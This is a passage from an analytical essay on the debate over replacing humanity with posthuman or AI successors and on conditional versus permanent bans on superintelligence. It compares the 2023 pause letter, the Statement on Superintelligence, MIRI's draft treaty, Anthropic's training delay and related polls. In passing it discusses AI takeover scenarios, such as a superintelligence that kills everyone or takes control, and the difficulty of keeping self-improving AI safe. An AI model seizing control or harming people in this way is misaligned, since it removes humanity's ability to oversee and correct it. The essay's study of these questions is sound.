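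Yudkowsky then wondered whether humans in their present form should be around at all, or were "kind of too sad in some ways". Torres omits the next sentence, in which Yudkowsky laughed and said he had friends who strongly disagreed with him about this. Yudkowsky then described a happy future of "beings of light" living in a computing fabric powered by the Sun. He said people might have enough "real sentiment" to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and keep it as a park.

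Torres reads the line about the park as a callous proposal to get rid of our species. In context, Yudkowsky seems to be talking about people who have moved elsewhere and are too fond of their old planet to dismantle it for materials. He suggests maintaining the Sun so that the park can outlast the Sun's natural life. He doesn't say what would happen to anyone who refused to leave.

Torres also writes that, according to Yudkowsky, everyone in the AI safety camp has always been fighting for this future. Yudkowsky did say it was always the point for "everyone who's been in this for a long time", but he immediately corrected himself, saying, "Maybe not literally everyone, but like, the whole old crew." He was therefore talking only about a group of veterans, though they include some of the field's founders.

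His remark about children is no better in context. He questioned whether it would be ethical to have human children once people could have transhuman ones, and compared having a human child to deliberately having "a very crippled child". He would let adults already alive accept eternal youth but refuse the "brain upgrades". If everyone followed this reasoning, no new Homo sapiens would be born, though existing ones need never die of old age. Of the three remarks, this is the closest to eugenics in the ordinary sense, because it concerns which kinds of children people ought to have.

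### Digital eugenics and the worthy successor

Torres calls the wish to replace our species with digital beings "digital eugenics". People could bring about this replacement by uploading their minds to computers or by building separate AIs that took over. Torres contrasts this with the biological transhumanism of Peter Thiel, who wants an immortal body and told *The New York Times* that he didn't want "just a computer program that simulates me". When the interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated long enough for the interviewer to remark on it, then said yes.

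Torres borrowed the phrase "digital eugenics" from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who gave a talk in 2024 on why people should build AI tools rather than AGI. Tegmark is one of the best-known safety advocates, and his pejorative term for replacing humans counts against the claim that safety advocates want this to happen. His colleague Anthony Aguirre titled his own case against AGI *Keep the Future Human*.

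Torres describes both digital eugenics and Thiel's transhumanism as pro-extinctionism, the view that our species should go extinct. Older pro-extinctionists mostly wanted nobody to come after us. The philosopher David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children for the sake of the biosphere. Both reject killing. Torres says the newer kind has spread widely in Silicon Valley.

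Some people clearly hold this view. Shiller concluded that we should "engineer our extinction" to free resources for artificial creatures, if we would lose fairly little by doing so. The roboticist Hans Moravec "cheerfully" concluded that humanity was living through its last century, and suggested ways to hurry its replacement by machines. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. Torres also quotes Google's co-founder Larry Page as saying that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but the words are Tegmark's, from his summary of Page's position in *Life 3.0*.

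Faggella has done the most to organise the idea. In June 2025 he held a symposium on it in a San Francisco mansion, and he says researchers from all the leading Western laboratories attended. He defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence "so capable and morally valuable" that you would gladly prefer it to humanity as the ruler of the world. He thinks creating such a successor is the great, and ultimately the only, moral aim of AGI. Yudkowsky told Faggella he would give up humanity for good successors if there were no other way, whereas Faggella wants the successors in charge even if humanity could manage perfectly well without them.

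A commenter on the blog of the mathematician Olle Häggström (Haggstrom), evidently Torres, also calls Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill pro-extinctionists. This stretches the label a long way, since none of the three argues that Homo sapiens should die out. Torres classes such people as pro-extinctionists because our species would probably not survive the world they hope for, but expecting a result is different from wanting it. Somebody who votes to raise a speed limit can foresee more deaths on the road without wanting them. The three may well care too little whether our species survives, but that is a different charge and needs a different name.

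### Four ways our species might end, or not

Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or cuts lives short. On a further-loss view, the absence of people afterwards is also bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit held a further-loss view. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also destroy the whole human future.

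Further-loss views differ over what is lost. For some people it is Homo sapiens itself, while for many longtermists it is all the good lives that anyone, human or posthuman, might have lived. Here is how these views, and that of Faggella and Shiller, apply to four cases:

| Case | Only suffering and early deaths count | Homo sapiens matters for its own sake | All future good lives count | A better successor should replace us |
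|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden killing, no successors | The worst possible catastrophe | Worse still | Far worse still | A disaster |
| Sudden killing, flourishing successors | Exactly as bad as with no successors | As bad, or nearly | Terrible, but much less bad than with no successors | A good result by a terrible method |
| Voluntary change over centuries | Not bad | A great loss | Good, if the successors live well | Good |
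| Humans and posthumans side by side | Depends how people are treated | Acceptable, if our species is secure | Good, if all live well | Good, if the successors rule |

Everyone in the table condemns a sudden killing of all humans that leaves no successors, which would be both terminal and final extinction. None of them would think the killing less bad if a worthless machine outlived its victims, so they can campaign together against a superintelligence that would kill everyone to make paperclips.

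The two sides disagree about cases where everyone is killed but flourishing successors follow. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next 10 million years. If each of those lives counts as much as each death today, the 8 billion deaths are only about one part in 60,000 of the total loss if no successors followed. Successors who lived as many good lives would make up for nearly all the rest. On the equivalence view they would make up for nothing, because the same 8 billion people would have died. Under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, the event would not be human extinction if the successors counted as our descendants and had the right moral status. Torres says it would be "more like genocide than omnicide" (the murder of everyone). Longtermists can still forbid the killing, and many do think killing people for the greater good is wrong,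 but they need a rule against murder to do so, because adding up the lives lost and gained doesn't rule it out.

If humans voluntarily become posthuman over centuries, that is terminal extinction by definition once the last Homo sapiens has gone. Palaeontologists call it pseudoextinction when a species disappears by evolving into another. Torres holds an equivalence view, "with some qualifications", and writes that our disappearance "would not be bad at all" if it came about because everyone freely chose to be childless. It is hard to see why it would be worse if everyone freely chose to have posthuman children. Yet this is one of the outcomes Torres has in mind when writing that the result of building superintelligence is "the same either way". Another is the killing of 8 billion people, whereas under voluntary change many generations could die content with how their grandchildren turned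 out.

Torres does have sympathies that would justify treating them alike. They are drawn to a further-loss view they call humanism, and urged readers of Truthdig to value our species "as an end in itself". That view needs its own defence, and philosophers disagree about it. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues against adding a special value for humanity's existence to the value of the lives people would live. Handfield, in *A good exit*, thinks the main reasons to prolong our species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. On Handfield's view, the people living through the change would have good reason to stop it if they minded it, but much less otherwise.

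A stronger objection is that the change might not be voluntary. A few companies could impose it on everyone else, or people could agree to it without understanding it. Torres argues that nobody can survive being uploaded. If a computer ran two copies of you and one died, you would be both alive and dead, which makes no sense, so neither copy can be you. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci calls uploading a very expensive form of suicide. If they are right, a population that willingly uploaded itself would have killed itself by mistake, and even an equivalence view would count that as a catastrophe. This argument against uploading doesn't apply to parents who alter their children's genes a little in each generation.

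If humans and posthumans live side by side, humans have not gone extinct, and Torres's third step fails. The remaining worry is about power. If there were 8 trillion digital minds and 8 billion people, giving each one vote would leave humans with about 0.1% of the votes. Humans would need protections that the majority could not repeal, and would have to secure them while they still had something to bargain with. MacAskill, who would like this future to go well, raised the same problem in *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*. He asked how humans could live with trillions of more capable AI beings in an "ethical and morally respectable way", and said nobody had yet offered a vision of it.

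## Pausing, conditional bans and permanent bans

Yudkowsky and Torres disagree about posthuman successors, but they agree that nobody should build a superintelligence now. Torres thinks nobody should ever build one, while Yudkowsky is open to building one later.

Saying "not yet" to a technology doesn't commit a person to accepting it later. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that stays in place at least until most scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. It doesn't say that governments should lift the prohibition once both conditions are met, so someone who wants a permanent ban can sign it honestly.

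Signatories have described the Statement in contradictory ways. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it simply demanded adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In Asia Times, another scientist who signed it called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Bengio described what researchers must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The historian Yuval Noah Harari called superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore thought creating it would be immoral as well as dangerous. Bengio's wording suggests that superintelligence could be built later, while Harari and Moore sound much closer to opposing it permanently.

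### The proposals compared

The signatories of the March 2023 pause letter wanted governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies refused to stop voluntarily. The companies were supposed to spend a six-month pause writing shared safety rules, but no leading company stopped. The signatories also wanted powerful systems to be developed only once there was confidence that their effects would be positive, but they didn't say who had to be confident or what should happen if the six months ended first.

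PauseAI, a protest group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes limits on the computation used to train an AI and on how fast it runs. Systems above the limits would be illegal unless countries agreed to raise the limits.

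The most detailed proposal is a full draft treaty from MIRI, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The word "premature" implies that there could be a right time. The paper accompanying the draft suggests that countries might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years and agree on which methods work, provided there are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build superintelligence. The treaty's duration clause, however, states only that the agreement "shall be of unlimited duration".

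The draft treaty would also make its ban hard to end. An executive council would have to agree to any amendment by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either government alone could keep the ban in force. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other countries could still use force to stop it from building a superintelligence.

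In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for going more slowly. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he said Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and he would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

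| Proposal | Length | Condition for lifting | Who decides | If the condition is never met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | At least six months | No specific test | Companies, or governments if companies refuse | Unclear |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | No limit | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified | The prohibition stays |
| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Unlimited, potentially decades | Examples only, such as a long record of success in alignment | A council led by the United States and China | The ban stays unless the council changes it |
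| PauseAI | No limit | Knowing how to build safely and keep democratic control | Governments, by treaty | The pause continues |
| *Keep the Future Human* | No limit | An international agreement to raise the limits | Governments | The limits stay |
| Stop AI | Permanent | None | Governments | Does not apply |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | At least six weeks, for one model | Better security and alignment | Anthropic | Anthropic could extend it |

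Amodei and the signatories of the Statement differ most in what they would do while the evidence is unclear. Amodei thinks it is possible to build AI safely and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", so Anthropic could keep building through ten years of ambiguous results from alignment research. The signatories want nobody to build until scientists are convinced that it can be done safely, so they would keep the ban in place for those ten years.

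In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay by itself would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic has also committed not to use each model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. This could have a larger effect. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

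Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless of what it was offered, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Development could therefore restart because of a rival's actions, a condition unrelated to safety. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) revised the second speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

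Other critics doubt that a company should be deciding this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and asks whether the industry should police itself. The two partly agree, since Amodei also wants laws, including a power for governments to block dangerous models. Anthropic has also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing AI. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

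### Why longtermists find delay cheap and "never" catastrophic

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom would accept a ten-million-year delay in settling our part of the universe in exchange for one percentage point less risk of losing the whole future, because that loss would be far worse than the delay. He also estimated that each second of delay means about a hundred trillion fewer possible human lives, even if all of them would be biological. Taken alone, that estimate might lead a utilitarian to side with the accelerationists.

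The exact trade depends on how good the odds are to begin with. Suppose the future has a probability p of going well if people build superintelligence now, and p + g if they wait D years out of a possible T. If every year is equally valuable, waiting is better when

(p + g)(1 − D/T) > p.

If the future lasts a billion years and waiting raises the chance of success from 99% to 100%, the break-even delay is ten million years. If waiting raises the chance from 50% to 51%, the break-even delay is nearly 20 million years, because one percentage point is a larger share of a smaller chance. A 50-year moratorium uses up only one part in 20 million of that future. When the chance of success would otherwise be 50%, the moratorium is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than one in 40 million.

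A permanent ban makes D equal to T, so the left side falls to zero no matter how much safer the ban makes people. The loss is then as large as the loss from extinction, but only if everything valuable about the future depends on superintelligence.

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom listed permanent stagnation alongside extinction as a kind of existential catastrophe. In this scenario, people survive but never reach "technological maturity", which is roughly the most productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve. Ord writes in *The Precipice* that a permanent freeze on technology would probably be an existential catastrophe too.

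A ban on superintelligence is much narrower than a freeze on technology. People could still use less powerful AI to help cure diseases, build fusion reactors and perhaps settle other planets. Whether they would be stagnating in Bostrom's sense depends on how far technology could advance without superintelligence. Suppose the best future without superintelligence is worth s times as much as the best future with it, and that a superintelligence built now has a probability p of turning out well. Leaving other dangers aside, someone who had to choose between building it now and never building it should choose never if s is greater than p. For example, someone who thinks the future without it would be half as good should choose a permanent ban if p is below 50%. Torres thinks the future without superintelligence would be better even than the best future with it, which makes s greater than 1 and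 the ban preferable whatever the value of p.

Longtermists who simply count possible lives get a tiny value for s. If ten billion people lived on Earth in each century for a billion years, that would be 10^17 lives. Bostrom's estimate for simulated people was 10^58, so s would be 10^−41. On these numbers, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a good superintelligence would be worth more than a billion happy years on Earth. Anyone who believed this would have a reason to break a ban that looked likely to last forever.

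Longtermists would not necessarily act on that calculation. Brennan writes that philosophers in these circles treat arguments from tiny probabilities of enormous gains as paradoxes and look for ways to avoid their conclusions. But the calculation shows why a longtermist can accept a century's delay and still be alarmed by a permanent ban. People who count only those now alive weigh delay differently, because every decade of waiting could mean the loss of lives they count.

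### The case for a permanent ban

Torres's main argument for "never" is that waiting won't help. In Truthdig, Torres quotes Yampolskiy's point that a self-improving AI constantly learns and rewrites its own code, so its makers would need a "perpetual safety device" to guarantee that every new version was as safe as the last. This is the basis of Yampolskiy's comparison with a perpetual motion machine. Torres concludes that annihilation is inevitable if anyone ever builds a superintelligence.

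The argument works if each rewrite has the same small chance of going wrong. If that chance is one in 1,000, the probability of surviving 1,000 rewrites is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and it falls towards zero with further rewrites. A superintelligence might get through 1,000 rewrites quickly.

But the chance that a rewrite makes the system unsafe need not stay the same. If it is 1% at the first rewrite and halves each time, the chances add up to only 2%, even over infinitely many rewrites, so the system has about a 98% chance of staying safe forever. The chance could fall like this if each version were better than the last at checking its successor. A superintelligence might also stop rewriting itself once it was good enough. And perpetual motion would break a known law of physics, whereas nobody has found a law that rules out safe self-improvement.

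The relevant theorems prove less than Torres needs. Rice's theorem of 1953 implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever do some forbidden thing. Engineers get around this by writing programs they can check. In 2009 a team in Australia finished a mathematical proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. Nobody can yet do anything comparable for a large neural network, which has no such specification.

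In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a version of Yampolskiy's problem in which an agent builds a successor only after proving that the successor's reasoning is trustworthy. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so the agent can't fully trust even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around this obstacle. The safest conclusion is that permanent safety is unproven and may be very hard to achieve. That is a good reason not to build a superintelligence now, but it doesn't show that people could never learn to build one safely.

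Another argument for a permanent ban is that nobody has the right to decide for everyone that superintelligence should be built. Aguirre raised the underlying complaint when he told the Future of Life Institute that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK". A person who declines to use a superintelligence would still die if it killed everybody. Similarly, a doctor may not enrol a patient in a dangerous trial just because other patients voted for it.

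Whether this argument supports "never" depends on how much consent it requires. If everyone must agree, the ban will be permanent, because eight billion people won't all agree. If a large majority is enough, the argument supports a conditional ban with a public vote, which is close to what the Statement's signatories want. A permanent ban also makes a choice for everyone, including people not yet born and patients whom a superintelligence might have cured. Still, a later generation could repeal the ban, but it couldn't undo a superintelligence that had taken control. This difference is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the builders, but a weaker reason to try to bind people who will live in 300 years.

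A permanent ban has a practical advantage that Torres doesn't mention. Under a conditional ban, any company that expects to profit from superintelligence has a reason to claim that the condition has been met, and to fund researchers who will say so. A permanent ban gives investors less prospect of future profit. They could still lobby for repeal, but they would have to argue openly that the law was wrong.

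### Enforcing a ban

Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes. Brennan replies that Torres also supports a moratorium, "perhaps even permanent", and that it is hard to see how governments could enforce one without threatening force. Torres called for a permanent ban in 2025 without explaining how it would work. Brennan also objects to Torres's earlier proposal to slow or completely halt technological innovation, noting that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, while 96% do now. That is a good objection to halting all innovation, but a ban on superintelligence would leave nearly all of medicine unaffected.

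Scher and colleagues' draft shows what enforcement might involve. Countries would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model in early 2025. Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep, outside a monitored building, more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, a country could sabotage or bomb another country's AI facilities.

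The draft also restricts research, because limits on chips would not work for long on their own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years, when it would become legal to train under supervision. After about eight and a half years it would take 10^22, and nobody would need permission to train it. So governments would have to keep track of researchers as well as machines. The draft would let them interview people who used to work on restricted topics and monitor where they work now.

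Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers, but think the present race is more dangerous to freedom, since it could leave a handful of people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable for a ban that lasts a few decades. Someone who wants a permanent ban has to defend the same powers for as long as anyone could build a superintelligence, and governments are likely to find new uses for a permanent surveillance system.

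A permanent ban would also have to work forever to keep people safe. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, it has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the same as the self-improving AI's chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. Torres could fairly reply that a failed ban is less bad than a failed AI, because governments might notice the failure and restore the ban before anyone finished building such an AI. But a permanent ban still doesn't make people permanently safe, so its supporters can't demand that alignment researchers guarantee safety forever when the ban can't guarantee it either.

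### What people say when a poll offers "never"

Most polls on superintelligence don't separate people who want it later from people who never want it. For example, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but people in either group could have given that answer.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked a more useful question when it surveyed 2,000 American adults shortly before publishing the Statement. Its headline figure was the 64% who wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, that figure combines about 34% who wanted superhuman AI only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe with 30% who thought nobody should ever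 develop it. Nearly half of the people counted as wanting to wait for proof of safety had therefore rejected superhuman AI altogether. With a sample of this size, each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the two groups may be equally large.

People may not hold these opinions firmly. A fuller analysis of the survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, while just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until somebody proves it safe. These shares add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. Many of them probably just wanted more caution. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That poll was about AI in general, and someone could consistently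 want to slow the development of chatbots and prevent the development of superintelligence.

The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and all these polls are American. Even so, the 30% figure counts against Torres's account of the movement. A good part of the public that safety advocates appeal to already agrees with Torres about the end goal, even if the leading advocates don't.

### Where today's allies would part

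If researchers proved that alignment was impossible, Yudkowsky, PauseAI, Torres and Stop AI could remain allies, because they would all want the ban to continue. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop. In practice, there would probably be no single proof, and people would disagree about whether decades of failure were conclusive. The conditional proposals describe what would end the ban, but not what would show that this condition can never be met. Yudkowsky might also want to keep enhancing human minds, which Torres would oppose, in the hope of finding a way to align AI.

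If researchers showed that a superintelligence would be safe, and the public wanted one, the alliance would break up. Yudkowsky would want it built, while Torres and Stop AI would still want it banned. Harari and Moore, who consider it unnecessary, would have to decide whether it should also be illegal. Gebru would probably dispute the evidence, since she doubts that anyone can test such a system. The 30% who chose "never" might find that most people now wanted superintelligence built.

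The hardest case for longtermists is one in which superintelligence is safe and the public still refuses it. The Statement's signatories are committed to leaving the prohibition in place, and PauseAI's demand for democratic control suggests the same position. MIRI's draft doesn't include public consent among its examples of conditions for lifting the ban, so the American and Chinese governments, which represent about a fifth of the world's people, could lift it against everyone else's wishes. A longtermist who regards permanent refusal as an existential catastrophe could spend a thousand years trying to persuade people and, by Bostrom's arithmetic, lose almost none of the future's value. But they would also have a motive to bypass the public, and other members of the coalition are entitled to ask whether they would do so.

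The ban on commercial whaling also began as a pause. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and to reconsider by 1990, after assessing whale stocks. In the early 1990s its scientists developed a method for setting catch limits that they considered safe, but by then many member countries opposed whaling altogether, and the ban stayed. The chair of the scientific committee resigned in protest in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Countries that had accepted a temporary ban felt that it had become permanent. Whales can survive a few countries breaking the rules, but an unsafe superintelligence built by a single country that left an AI treaty could kill everyone.

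If alignment remains unsolved for a century, a conditional ban and a permanent ban will require the same thing throughout that time. A longtermist would consider the delay negligible, since it would take up only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. The danger is that the ban might not last. With a 1% chance of collapse each year, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting the century. Yudkowsky would therefore want alignment researchers to hurry, in case the ban collapsed before they had finished. Lifland might favour slowly restarting development if China seemed determined to build a superintelligence anyway. Torres would see the risk of collapse as a reason to strengthen the ban.

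These differences hardly matter to a campaign for stopping now. Nobody has met any of the conditions, so supporters of conditional and permanent bans both want a ban now, and both can sign the Statement as worded. Leaving open whether the ban should be permanent may even strengthen a coalition, because neither the 34% nor the 30% is a majority alone.

The difference between a conditional and a permanent ban matters a good deal to anyone drafting a treaty. Supporters of a conditional ban want governments to fund alignment research during the halt, while Torres has written that the purpose of stopping should not be to let that research catch up. The two sides also have reason to disagree about what to do with AI chips. Scher and colleagues would keep existing chips in monitored buildings, partly so that people can go on using today's models. They acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty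 could then build a superintelligence fairly quickly, whereas it might need a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Someone who expects to need the chips again will think dismantling them gives up too much, while someone who never wants a superintelligence has much less reason to object.
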